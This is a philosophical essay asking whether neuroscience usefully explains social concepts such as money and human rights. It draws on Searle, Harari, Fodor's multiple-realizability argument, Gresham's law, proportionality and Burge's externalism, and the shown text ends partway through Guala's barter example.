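# Whether neural-level explanations of money, human rights and other social concepts are useful

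## What there is to explain about money and human rights

Money and human rights are social concepts because whether they apply to a thing or a person depends on what a community recognises. A slip of printed paper is money where people treat it as money. Philosophers call this an institutional fact, because it holds only as long as people collectively treat something as having a status. A prisoner's right to a trial is another example. Every act of recognition happens in somebody's brain, so one might expect neuroscience to help explain money and rights. Alternatively, one might think that the useful explanation is economic, legal or psychological, and that the neurons are irrelevant.

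A woman hands a baker a five-euro note and leaves with a loaf. In physical terms, a sheet of cotton paper moves from one hand to another and a lump of baked starch moves the other way. In neural terms, light from the note sets off activity in her retina and visual cortex, other regions compare the loaf's value with its price, and motor neurons drive the muscles of her arm. In psychological terms, she wants bread, believes the baker will take the note and decides to buy. In institutional terms, she pays the price in legal tender, ownership of the loaf passes to her, and the baker now has taxable takings.

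All four descriptions can be true of the same half-minute. A level of explanation is the vocabulary an explanation uses, so "her motor neurons fired" belongs to the neural level and "she owed him five euros" to the social one. A neural-level explanation cites neurons, circuits or brain regions. A higher-level explanation cites beliefs, rules, institutions or functions, and leaves out how they are physically implemented.

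### Four targets of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of the payment may want to know quite different things, and neuroscience can explain some of them better than others.

One thing to explain is the institution of money, including why a five-euro note buys bread when an equally well-printed flyer would not. The explanation involves a central bank, a body of law and the baker's confidence that his flour merchant will accept the note in turn. If a customer had a stroke and lost all grasp of money, the note in her hand would still be worth five euros, so even a complete account of her brain would not explain why it buys bread.

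The same stroke would be excellent evidence about the concept of money, meaning how a person represents it. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, gives the example of a dog that looks at a dollar bill and sees paper and ink, where a person sees a dollar. Larue attributes the difference to language, which lets people represent a thing as having a status. The brain is an obvious place to look for part of the explanation of that ability, whatever the full explanation is.

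Another thing to explain is why she paid. *Money and Mental Contents* (Vooys and Dick, 2019) distinguishes an exchange, which is only what changes hands, from a transaction, which includes the reason. Someone who accepts a five-dollar bill for what it will buy later accepts it as money. Someone who accepts it to use as a bookmark is bartering, although an onlooker would see no difference. The paper takes this point from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who notes that driving a mile south for ice cream and driving a mile south to flee an accident are different actions that contain the same act. An explanation of the action therefore has to include the reason. Recording the neurons that move the arm would probably not reveal it, but recording whatever in the brain carries the reason might. When someone buys compulsively, against her own wishes, a neural account could well explain the purchase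 better than her stated reasons do.

The last thing to explain is how money arose and spread. Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, sets out two rival theories. On the commodity theory, money is a good that people already valued and that freed them from a problem with barter, where I can buy from you only if you want what I have. On the credit theory, states introduced money so that people could pay taxes with it. Raikkonen (2023), in a thesis on the credit theory, calls the story of money's origin in barter popular but historically uncorroborated. Settling this requires evidence from archives and excavations. Larue warns that a model showing how money could have arisen doesn't prove that it did arise that way. Brain research could at most help explain why people have money and dogs don't, since human brains presumably changed very little over the centuries in which coinage spread.

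Questions about human rights divide in the same way. For example, one can ask why a prisoner can invoke the right not to be tortured in court, what someone who has the concept of that right understands, why a particular guard refused an order to torture, or how the idea of the right arose. Whether a neural explanation is useful depends on which of these questions it is meant to answer.

### Searle's account of institutional facts

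Much of the debate about institutions such as money starts from the work of the American philosopher John Searle. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle observes that a penknife does its job because of its physical structure, while a banknote can do its job only because people collectively accept it as having a certain status. He calls this kind of function a status function. People can accept a status without enthusiasm or even attention, and he thinks status functions tend to work best when people take them so much for granted that they no longer notice them.

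Searle's formula for how people assign such a status is "X counts as Y in context C". For a dollar bill, X is a piece of paper issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money, and C is the United States. He calls such a rule constitutive because it creates the activity it governs. Chess would not exist without its rules, whereas people could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married.

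The status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. The woman's note gives her the power to buy things and settle debts. Once she has paid, the baker has a duty to hand over the loaf, and a reason to do so whether or not he feels like it. People create the status and its powers through language. American notes carry the words "this note is legal tender for all debts public and private", and Searle points out that the officials who print this make the notes legal tender by representing them as legal tender, rather than reporting a fact or giving an order.

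The best-known problem for the formula is money in a bank account. The philosopher Barry Smith raised it with Searle in *The Construction of Social Reality*, their published exchange. A blip on a computer disk seems to be a record of money rather than money itself, so there seems to be no X for the status to attach to. Searle came to agree, and now emphasizes the powers that people hold. Larue thinks he conceded too quickly, because bank records are stored on physical machines, and if every bank lost every record, the money would be gone, just as it is when somebody burns a hundred-dollar bill.

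Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, has a deeper complaint, which is that the formula picks out which things are money without telling anyone what money is. His own answer is a bundle of causal powers, such as the power to pay and to store value, that a whole structure of other institutions keeps in being. Hindriks tries to save the formula by splitting it in two, with one rule for what a thing must be like to count as a euro or a yen and another for the powers that anything with the status of money confers. (Francesco Guala, a rival of Searle's, would count as money whatever does money's work, regardless of what people believe about it.)

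Searle explains human rights in the same way, with one difference. Most rights come from a position within an existing institution. For example, an owner has property rights and a spouse has marital rights. He says the ingenuity of human rights lies in treating simply being human as a status that carries rights, an idea he thinks took its present form only with the European Enlightenment. In the formula, X is any human being, Y is a holder of rights, and C is everywhere.

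Human rights fit this account less comfortably than the banknote does. Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, objects that an account built on collective acceptance weakens moral notions such as right and duty, because it makes human rights depend on being accepted. If nobody in a slave-holding society accepted a right against enslavement, it would seem to follow that the slaves had no such right. Nobody has a parallel worry about the euro. Searle thinks human rights can be justified by combining a theory of human nature with a theory of what is valuable. For example, people are by nature creatures that speak, and free speech is worth having. But that looks like a reason why a society ought to accept the right, and Miller's worry is about people in societies that have not accepted it.

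### Harari and the word "fiction"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari puts the dependence on minds more strongly. In *Sapiens*, he writes that there are "no nations, no money, no human rights" outside people's common imagination. Collins quotes this passage in *Sapiens by Yuval Noah Harari* in order to attack it. Harari told Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, that money is "a story, a fiction", and he too uses the example of a bakery, where you hand a stranger a worthless piece of paper and get bread that you can eat. When people stop believing the story, he says, everything collapses. People imagine things with their brains, so if money existed only in the imagination, a brain scanner would seem a sensible tool for studying it.

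One objection is that a bank can enforce a debt, but nobody can enforce a fiction. Suppose the baker borrowed to buy his oven. Even if he stops believing in the loan, in banks and in euros, the bank can still go to court and a bailiff can take the oven. A reader who stops believing in a novel faces no such consequence. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, quoted in The New York Review of Books, describes states lending their coercive powers to enforce the legal rights of people who hold capital. Mäki includes contracts, taxes, property rights and the state among the institutions that support money. He concludes that money could not vanish merely because people stopped believing in it, since the whole system around it would have to go. He grants that a particular currency is more fragile and can collapse when people lose faith in it.

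Harari could fairly reply that the bailiff has authority only because enough people accept the court's, so the force behind the debt also depends on acceptance. Searle would agree with much of this. He says that nearly every political system needs police and soldiers behind it, yet dictators who have plenty of both live in fear of losing acceptance. Money therefore still depends on what people collectively accept, even when debts are enforced. But enforcement does show that what any one person believes hardly matters, and that collective acceptance consists largely of things people do to each other, in places such as courtrooms and tax offices.

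"Fiction" still seems to me the wrong word, because telling a story about a dragon doesn't produce a dragon, whereas a community that keeps treating its notes as money thereby has money. This contrast is already implicit in Searle. Individuals can still be wrong about money. Mäki describes a shopper who offers a note for a piece of cheese, sincerely believing the note is genuine, and learns from the cashier that it is counterfeit. Everyone in a society could be wrong about that particular note, but according to an argument by David-Hillel Ruben that Mäki discusses, they could not all be wrong that they have money, because their all believing it and trading accordingly is enough to make it true.

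*A Response to Yuval* (2019) draws a different distinction, between conventions, which result from a collective decision, and beliefs such as the belief in ghosts, which people never agreed to hold. It argues that Harari confuses the two. Requiring a collective decision is too strict. Searle allows that a group can gradually come to treat Sally as the boss without ever deciding to, and the economist Carl Menger thought that money itself was an unintended result of individuals' trading. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, contrasts Menger's view with Searle's.

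Enforcement is a weaker reason to call human rights real than to call debts real. A right that a court upholds is in much the same position as the baker's loan, but a prisoner whose government ignores the right has no one to enforce it. Anyone who relies on enforcement to argue against Harari must either concede that the prisoner's right is closer to a fiction or defend it on moral grounds that don't depend on courts. Collins makes a different objection. He argues that if the Code of Hammurabi and the American Declaration of Independence are equally myths, Harari has no ground for his later criticisms of nationalism and data-hungry companies. This charge of relativism bears more on whether human rights can be justified than on what kind of thing a banknote is.

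### Being physical and having a physical explanation

Searle insists that there is only one world, and that its institutional part grows out of its physical part. Larue makes the same point about the bill, which is one object with both physical and institutional properties. Both remarks are consistent with token physicalism, the claim that every particular event, including every payment, is a physical event. If the woman pays by card, the payment consists entirely of electrical signals, changes to magnetic traces on banks' disks and whatever happens in the brains of those involved.

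Reduction requires much more. It means deriving the laws or kinds of one science from those of a more basic one. For instance, physicists can use the mechanics of molecules to derive the rule that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Reducing economics in this way would mean finding something in physics or neuroscience that corresponds to "money" as neatly as the motion of molecules corresponds to pressure.

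Multiple realization, in which one higher-level kind consists of physically different things in different cases, is an obstacle to reduction. Money is an excellent example. Hindriks lists squirrel pelts in medieval Finland and large limestones with holes in them on the island of Yap, as well as metal, paper and electronic records. The philosopher Jerry Fodor based a famous argument against reduction on this kind of variety. Some philosophers try to reduce institutions to something simpler, but they tend to stop well above the level of neurons. For example, J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis, whose work Hindriks reviews, replace Searle's statuses with ordinary objects towards which people have reasons to act in certain ways, and reasons belong to psychology.

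The claim that money is nothing over and above physical things differs from the claim that money is best explained physically, so one can consistently accept that every payment is physical while thinking that physics explains payments badly. A forged note could match a genuine one molecule for molecule, and examining the two would not tell them apart, yet only the genuine one would be legal tender. They would differ in who made them and where. Making each note would also be a physical event, so the example is compatible with token physicalism. But a physicist who wanted to state the difference would have to trace particles back through a printing works, a central bank and the votes that gave the bank its authority, and it is hard to see how she could tell which motions mattered without already knowing what a central bank is. Scanning the brain of a shopper using the notes would not help her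 either, because the shopper takes both for genuine.

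## The argument that physical and neural detail is irrelevant

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, uses the fact that money takes many physical forms to argue that the special sciences (all sciences except basic physics, including economics, psychology and biology) need not reduce to physics. Many philosophers at the time held that they all should in the long run. Fodor thought many of these philosophers were confusing reduction with token physicalism, the view that every event the sciences describe is a physical event. He accepts that every payment is a physical event but denies that the laws of economics therefore reduce to the laws of physics.

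### From economics to neurology

Suppose economists have discovered a law of the form S1 → S2, meaning that situations of kind S1 bring about situations of kind S2. On the account of reduction that Fodor attacks, reducing this law to physics takes three more laws:

1. S1 ↔ P1. A situation is of kind S1 exactly when it is of kind P1, where P1 is a kind that appears in the laws of physics.
2. S2 ↔ P2. The same holds for S2 and another physical kind, P2.
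3. P1 → P2. This is a law of physics.

Philosophers call the first two statements "bridge laws" because each connects a term from economics with a term from physics. The economic law follows from the three statements together, because any S1 situation is a P1 situation, P1 situations bring about P2 situations, and any P2 situation is an S2 situation.

Reduction requires a physical natural kind for every economic one. Fodor uses "natural kind" to mean a kind that figures in a science's laws, so some true descriptions of an event will not do for P1. His example is being transported to a point less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower, which is true of a great many events but figures in no science's laws.

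Fodor's test case is the monetary exchange, which people have made with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would have to be "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Fodor thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if such a list turned out to be a natural kind of physics. He imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who, after the end of history, finds a physical description that fits every payment anyone ever made. Even that would not be a bridge law, because laws also have to cover cases that could have happened, and the description might not fit a currency that was never invented.

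Fodor says that these reasons are not conclusive. Whether economic kinds match physical kinds is an empirical question, and they could turn out to match even though they don't appear to.

He then claims that psychology is unlikely to reduce to neurology, for reasons similar to those he gives for economics. In 1974 there was firm evidence only for very rough matches between types of psychological state and types of brain state. The nervous system might well achieve the same psychological end by many different neural means, as the physiological psychologist Karl Lashley believed. Machines might also have a psychology without neurons, in which case no neural kind could match a psychological kind in every possible case. Fodor remarks that this leaves the classical view of the unity of science "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation".

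The step from economics to psychology is weaker than the argument about money. Wampum and cheques are plainly different physically, but it is much harder to show that two bakers who both believe a note is genuine are in different kinds of brain state. Fodor claims only that such variety is possible. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, describe an objection from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who think philosophers exaggerate the variety by sorting mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Examined closely enough, everyone's brain is different, and so are everyone's beliefs about banknotes. Bechtel and Mundale argue that the mismatch disappears once both are sorted at the same level of detail.

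Fodor's claim of irrelevance is also limited in scope. He says that whether the physical descriptions of various payments have anything in common is "entirely irrelevant" to the truth of an economic generalisation about them. On his account, physical processes can still be relevant to how each payment happens, because the real point of reduction is to explain the mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. He expects those mechanisms to explain the exceptions too, as when someone fully intends to pay but fails because her hand cramps. An economist could get rid of every exception by counting each physical kind of money as a separate kind of thing, but would then have no generalisations about money left.

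### Gresham's law with two coins

Fodor's example of an economic law is Gresham's law. As Loewer (2009) states it in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, if two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people will hoard the kind with the higher intrinsic value, and the other will eventually drive it out of circulation.

Suppose the law obliges shops to accept an old silver coin and a new one at the same face value of 1.00, though the old coin contains silver worth 1.10 and the new one silver worth 0.60. A customer who owes 1.00 can pay with either, so she spends the new coin and keeps the old one, which she can melt down and sell for 0.10 more than it would buy in a shop. She gains even more if she can get the silver struck into new coins, because a hundred old coins contain enough for about 183 new ones before the mint takes its fee. Once enough people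 have worked this out, shops receive only new coins.

If a physicist recorded the path of every atom in a thousand towns where this happened, her record would contain the final position of every coin. But it would not include the fact that the coins in the chests and tills had the same face value, or that this was why people treated them differently. It also would not include what would have happened under a different law. If shops had been free to accept the old coin at 1.10, a customer would have lost nothing by spending it.

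Loewer makes a similar point with a demon that knows the exact physical state of Germany in the 1920s, when paper money flooded the economy and people hoarded gold coins. The demon could calculate the country's later physical state without realising that gold had gone out of circulation. A better-informed demon would also know which physical states amount to hoarding. According to Loewer, Fodor and the philosopher Philip Kitcher would say that even this demon lacks the explanation, because it can't see how the German case generalises to others.

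Kitcher gives an example, which Loewer quotes, about births in London. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born there in each of the previous 82 years. Adding up the physical and chemical histories of every conception could in principle account for every birth, but the 82-year run would still look like a gigantic coincidence. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained the run by natural selection acting on the sex ratio.

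Loewer replies on behalf of the better-informed demon that it could in principle establish the generalisation, at least if the law has no exceptions. If the demon knows every physical state that would count as introducing bad money, and every state that would count as hoarding good money, it can check that states of the first kind lead to states of the second. But a list of these states lacks a short description of which states belong on it and why.

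### Pegs, pigeons and payments

The philosopher Hilary Putnam makes the case against detail with a simpler example, which Sober (1999) describes and criticises in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometry explains why, since the peg is narrower than the square hole but the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. Putnam thinks that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because nearly all of that detail makes no difference to the result. A steel peg of the same size would behave the same way as a wooden one.

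Proportionality is an attempt to explain what is wrong with the longer description. It requires a cause to contain enough detail to make the difference to the effect, and no more. The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells it. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. It is better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. It would be equally wrong to say that she pecked because it was coloured, since she would have ignored a blue one. The philosopher of science James Woodward has developed the idea further. In *Causation in biology* (2010), he writes that changes in the cause should "line up" with changes in the effect.

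One can apply the same test to the woman in the bakery by varying what she offers for her five-euro loaf.

| What she offers | Material | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-euro note | Printed cotton paper | Five euros | She has paid for the loaf |
| Five one-euro coins | Metal discs | Five euros | She has paid for the loaf |
| A card | Signals between machines | Five euros in her account | She has paid for the loaf |
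| The same note, after the issuer has cancelled it | Printed cotton paper | No longer money | The baker refuses it |
| A perfect forgery | Printed cotton paper | Never money | She gets the loaf but has not paid |

In the first three cases the material changes, but the status stays the same and the sale goes through. The cancelled note is made of the same printed cotton as a valid one but no longer counts as money, so the sale fails. Her offering him five euros is therefore a more proportional cause of the sale than her offering him a piece of printed cotton, because she also offers him printed cotton when the note is cancelled.

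The forgery complicates this. The baker hands over the loaf because he believes the note is genuine, and he would do so even if it were forged. But whether she has settled her debt depends on whether the note is actually genuine. The proportional explanation of his action is therefore psychological, while the proportional explanation of the debt is institutional.

Yablo wants explanations to stop at the psychological level. In *Superproportionality and mind-body relations* (2001), he considers the worry that neural states leave no causal role for mental states, and answers that causes should be proportional to their effects. If a few of the baker's neurons had fired a millisecond later, he would presumably still have believed the note was genuine and handed over the loaf. In that case the exact pattern of firing, like the scarlet of Sophie's target, is more specific than the effect requires.

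But proportionality may not single out the level its defenders want. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) examines Woodward's interventionist account, on which a cause is roughly something that would change the effect if you changed it. She argues that the account either fails to favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or recommends explanations so general that they are almost vacuous.

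Both problems could arise in the bakery. The note, the baker and the rest of the town could be in many different physical states, and any change in whether the sale goes through lines up with some change in those states, so a sufficiently complete physical description seems to pass the test. At the other extreme, saying that the sale went through because she offered "something that would get her the loaf" lines up perfectly with the effect but explains nothing.

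*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* likewise argues that proportionality cannot defend the special sciences against Kim's exclusion argument, which holds that when a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, a mental cause contributes nothing further. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulates proportionality in response to criticism of this kind and adds a notion of conditional irrelevance. Even so, proportionality works best for comparing descriptions that have already been proposed, such as "red" and "scarlet", and is less convincing as a proof that the best description always comes from a higher level.

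### Whether more detail makes an explanation worse

Sober thinks Putnam has confused an explanation that contains more detail than he wants with one that fails to explain. It would be a mistake to say that the peg went through the square hole because it was green, since its colour has no effect on where it fits. But the arrangement of the peg's particles gives it its size and shape, so a description of them includes the cause along with a great deal else.

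Sober argues that the particles in a peg can't be shown to be irrelevant just by pointing out that different particles in a peg of the same size would have produced the same result. He says a fair test would also have to change the peg's size while leaving every particle as it was. Nobody can do this even in imagination, because the arrangement of the particles fixes the size. So the test gives no reason to attribute the result to the size rather than the particles.

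Sober thinks smoking shows why detail can be worth having. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. For illustration, let 60% of smokers inhale a carcinogen that gives them a 20% chance of lung cancer, and let the other 40% inhale one that gives them a 5% chance. The risk for smokers in general is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 14%. This average is correct, but each individual smoker's risk is either 20% or 5%. Sober adds that the two carcinogens might tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments. It would then help a doctor to know which carcinogen a patient had inhaled.

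The same could be true of payments. If card machines failed one time in fifty and banknotes hardly ever did, a baker with a long queue would want to know what each customer was paying with, even though both methods have the same status.

Sober concludes that science aims at both breadth and depth. A higher-level explanation is usually broader, because it covers wooden and steel pegs together, while a lower-level one is usually deeper, because it includes details that the broader one leaves out. He calls the choice between them a matter of taste, which is convincing as long as both explanations answer the same question. It is less convincing when somebody asks what all the towns with hoarded silver had in common, because a separate atomic history of each town, however deep, doesn't answer that. But Sober is right that multiple realizability doesn't make the higher-level explanation better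 in general or the lower-level one bad.

### Whether a scattered kind can have laws

Fodor's argument also depends on the claim that a law cannot connect long lists of unrelated items. He gives the example of two laws, that sunlight causes plants to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. He doesn't think it is also a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He admits that nobody is strictly forced to agree, but says that anyone who disagrees will need a new account of what a natural kind is.

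Sober is not persuaded by that threat, since the inconvenience of giving up a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. He also doubts that laws containing lists can be clearly distinguished from laws that do not. For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and "above 100°C" is a short way of listing those temperatures. One could reply that water boils by the same process at each temperature, whereas wampum and cheques change hands by different processes. Sober accepts this difference but does not see why it should prevent a list from appearing in a law. If he is right, physicists could in principle derive Gresham's law from physics using a very long list, and the derivation would explain why the law holds.

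The philosopher Jaegwon Kim draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same variety. According to Loewer, Kim reasons that a kind such as money and the complete list of its physical forms apply to exactly the same things in every physically possible world, so either both can support predictions about new cases or neither can. Kim thinks neither can. For example, a study of how banknotes burn would not show how shells burn, even though both have served as money. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock quotes and rejects Kim's conclusion that multiple realizability would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Loewer reports Fodor's reply that evidence supports a generalisation under a particular description, so evidence about money need not count as evidence about the list of its physical forms.

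Kim and others also suggest reducing such kinds case by case. Human pain might reduce to one kind of neural state and octopus pain to another, even if nothing physical corresponds to pain in general. Similarly, there could be one physical account of paying in silver and another of paying by card. Sober replies that reducing human pain this way is perfectly good but leaves pain in general unreduced. This is less of a setback for neuroscience than Fodor's argument suggests, because a researcher who wants to know how people understand money can study human brains alone.

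Whether money is a useful kind depends partly on whether what economists learn about one form of it holds for others. Todorović and Bregant argue that Gresham's law, Fodor's own example, would almost certainly fail for any non-metal currency, because people profit from the law by melting good coins and having them restruck as lighter ones, which nobody can do with shells, paper or plastic.

Todorović and Bregant take a historical case from the economists Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near the territory of her rival, the Count of Flanders, to make coins that looked almost exactly like his but contained slightly less metal. The Count's monetary officer complained that ordinary people accepted the two as equal. Specialists who could tell them apart could melt down the Count's coins, turn them into the Duchess's and keep the difference. Todorović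 and Bregant add that the government has to enforce the legal rate between the coins, and that economists still disagree about exactly when the law holds. They conclude that explaining the law takes chemistry, psychology and history as well as economics.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that the material of money never matters. Fodor's list of wampum, dollar bills and cheques shows that money varies, but not that Gresham's law holds for every kind. Still, the claim about metal seems too strong. In Loewer's German example, the bad money that drove out the gold was paper. The good money doesn't have to be something people can melt, either. If prisoners use cigarettes as money and agree that every cigarette counts the same, they will smoke the fresh ones and pay with the stale ones.

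The important property seems to be that the better money is worth more in some other use than as payment. Silver has this property because people can melt it, and a fresh cigarette has it because people can smoke it. An economist therefore needs to know only enough about the material to tell what else people can do with it. Similarly, the peg can be wood or steel, but not soft rubber, which someone could squeeze through the round hole.

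Todorović and Bregant also question Fodor's assumption that the terms in a scientific law must name natural kinds. Physicists refer to ideal gases and frictionless planes, which do not exist, and this is not considered a flaw in physics. Todorović and Bregant treat Gresham's law as a model that fits the world only under certain background conditions, which other sciences help to identify. This would explain why the law has exceptions. Fodor could accept most of this account, since he too expects lower-level sciences to explain exceptions. He and they disagree about whether such explanations make the sciences more unified than he thought.

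### What survives

Loewer agrees with Fodor that the old model of reduction fails, but objects to Fodor's replacement. Fodor wrote that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", not because of limits on what people can find out. Loewer takes him to mean that some economic laws are facts over and above the laws of physics.

To test this, Loewer imagines two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and physical laws. Gresham's law is an additional, irreducible law in only one of them. Since coins and hoards are physical, the same people hoard the same coins in both worlds. What would have happened if a government had acted differently is also the same in both, because the physical facts and laws determine that too. Economists in the two worlds could gather the same evidence and make the same predictions. The additional law might matter to what would happen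 if physics were different, but no experiment could check this. Loewer therefore considers such irreducible laws redundant.

Sober describes a related asymmetry. If the physical facts determine all the others, someone who knew every physical fact about the bakery could not improve her predictions by learning that the note was money. But someone who knew only the economic facts could often improve hers by learning a physical one, such as that the card machine had a loose wire.

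Loewer prefers a more modest kind of independence, one of concepts and evidence. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how physics makes them true, and an economist can state and test Gresham's law without describing atoms. On this view, economists pick out patterns that physics generates and that people have reason to care about. Loewer admits that nobody has yet explained in detail how so many moving particles follow such patterns, though he thinks the physics of heat offers a start.

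The modest view survives all of these objections. It also fits the view that the best explanations need not be found at the fundamental level, which Robertson and Wilson (2024) describe in *Levels of Explanation* as the growing orthodoxy among philosophers. This doesn't imply that lower-level explanations are bad or that their details never matter. *Autonomy generalised* makes the position more precise by allowing independence to be partial, so that once you know the higher-level facts, some lower-level details make no further difference but others still do. For example, if you know a coin's legal rate and what its metal would fetch elsewhere, it makes little difference to your prediction whether the metal is silver or gold, but it may still matter how easily the metal melts.

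The same question applies to the baker's brain. If he believes the note is genuine and wants to make the sale, the timing of particular neurons will rarely change what anyone should expect him to do. But suppose a stroke has left him able to recognise banknotes but unable to subtract. Nobody could predict from his beliefs about the note that he would give the wrong change, and the damage to his brain would help explain why he did. Fodor would probably treat this as a lapse that physiology can explain and that is of no interest to psychological theory. But that is a judgement about what should interest psychologists, and it doesn't follow from the variety of things people have used as money.

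## The argument that social concepts depend on more than one brain

Fodor's argument relies on variety, so it would be much weaker if everyone who understood money turned out to have the same kind of brain state. Another argument against neural explanation would be unaffected. It holds that even a full description of any one person's brain state doesn't settle whether something is money or whether someone has a right.

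Philosophers state the argument in terms of supervenience. Facts about money would supervene on the state of a customer's brain if any difference in those facts required a difference in her brain. A single pair of situations in which her brain is the same but the facts about money differ would refute the claim that they supervene on it, and such pairs are easy to find.

### A forgery, a cancelled note and an unknown right

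Suppose two customers with matching brains each pay with a five-euro note, one genuine and the other a perfect forgery. Only the customer with the genuine note has legally settled her debt. If the forger has died without telling anyone, neuroscientists could scan every living brain in Europe and still not find out which customer owes money.

On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that India's 500 and 1,000 rupee notes, which made up about 86% of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. A farmer who had gone to bed early without hearing the news would no longer have been able to count on settling a debt with a 500 rupee note after midnight, even though the announcement had not yet affected her brain. The note would not have been worthless, because people could still pay the old notes into a bank until the end of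 December. Similarly, a woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow before any news reaches her. Once the farmer heard the announcement, her brain might well respond differently to the note, and neuroscientists have tested for such a difference with withdrawn coins. But that response would be a result of the note's new status, not its cause.

People can also have rights they don't know about. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gives a foreigner who is arrested the right to have her consulate told. Most travellers have never heard of this right. The treaty also requires the police to inform her of it, which would make no sense if she had the right only once she knew about it. In 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, by not telling them about this right after their arrest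 in Arizona.

This conclusion holds whether or not human rights need anyone's acceptance. If they do, as Searle thinks, the acceptance has to be collective, so the prisoner's own brain can't supply it. If they don't, as Miller's objection to Searle suggests, her brain state is even less likely to give her the right.

### Thoughts that depend on other people

A defender of neural explanation could accept all this and still argue that the concept of money is a subject for neuroscience. Whether a note is money may depend on a central bank, but the thought that it is money is surely in somebody's head.

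The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, rejects even this compromise. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. The man is surprised but accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

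Burge then asks us to imagine the same man in a different community. Up to the moment he tells the doctor his fear, he has the same physical history, feels the same pains, and hears and says the same words. The only difference is that doctors use and dictionaries define "arthritis" in this community to also cover some ailments outside the joints, including the kind he has in his thigh.

In this second community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does, so he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true. His body is the same in both communities, but his thoughts differ because other people use a word differently. Burge adds that the example would still work if the man dropped dead on first mentioning his fear, so the difference can't come from anything the doctor says afterwards.

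Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls Burge's version "social externalism" because, in his view, a thought's content depends on the norms of a social environment.

One can construct a similar case about money. Suppose a shopper in Paris believes that supermarket vouchers are legal tender. He is wrong, but if his community had used "legal tender" for a wider category that included vouchers, the same brain state would have given him a true belief about that category. Burge's argument needs a thinker who understands a concept only partly, and many people understand money only partly. Guala (2020) remarks in *Money as an Institution and Money as an Object* that most people would struggle to explain what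 money is in general.

Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction that he was wrong about his illness. This counts against the objection that he has a private concept, covering both joints and thighs, that he would have in either community. If he had been using a private concept, he could have told the doctor that they were talking about different things. The philosopher Michael McKinsey objects on other grounds. He argues that the conclusion we should draw from Burge's discussion poses no serious problem for individualism, the view that a person's mental states depend only on facts about that person alone.

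Even if Burge is right, the man feels the same pains, worries in the same way and says the same sentence to his doctor in both communities, and a single neural explanation would account for all of that. Neuroscience could also explain how he stores and uses whatever he has learned about "arthritis". But identifying which illness he is thinking about would also require knowing how his neighbours use the word.

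### What money requires of other people

Philosophers disagree about what other people have to contribute for something to be money. Searle thinks they have to accept it collectively, and that this can't be broken down into what each person separately intends. *How Many People Does It Take to Make a Dollar?* (Dick, 2024) retells his example of two violinists, for whom playing a piece together in an orchestra is different from happening to play in time with each other in separate rooms.

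One difficulty is that some social facts don't depend on anyone accepting them. The philosopher Amie Thomasson, whom Vooys and Dick discuss, points out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody in it intends this, and that a society can be racist even if all its members would deny it. Neuroscientists might search every brain in a country during a severe recession and never find the belief that there was one. A recession still depends on minds, because it involves people deciding to buy less or hire fewer workers, but they can make those decisions without having the concept of a recession.

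Thomasson's examples leave open whether institutions, as opposed to other social facts, require collective acceptance. Guala argues that some do not, citing apartheid. He says it did not rest on a group's agreement, since its whole point was to deny that black and white people belonged to the same community. Searle could answer that the officials who enforced apartheid collectively accepted its laws, even though they imposed those laws on people who did not.

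Guala's own account of money is functional. Money is whatever works as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account in a given society. To show what work this is, Guala describes a society of three people:

- Jack has apples and wants fish.
- Jill has fish and wants eggs.
- Judy has eggs and wants apples.

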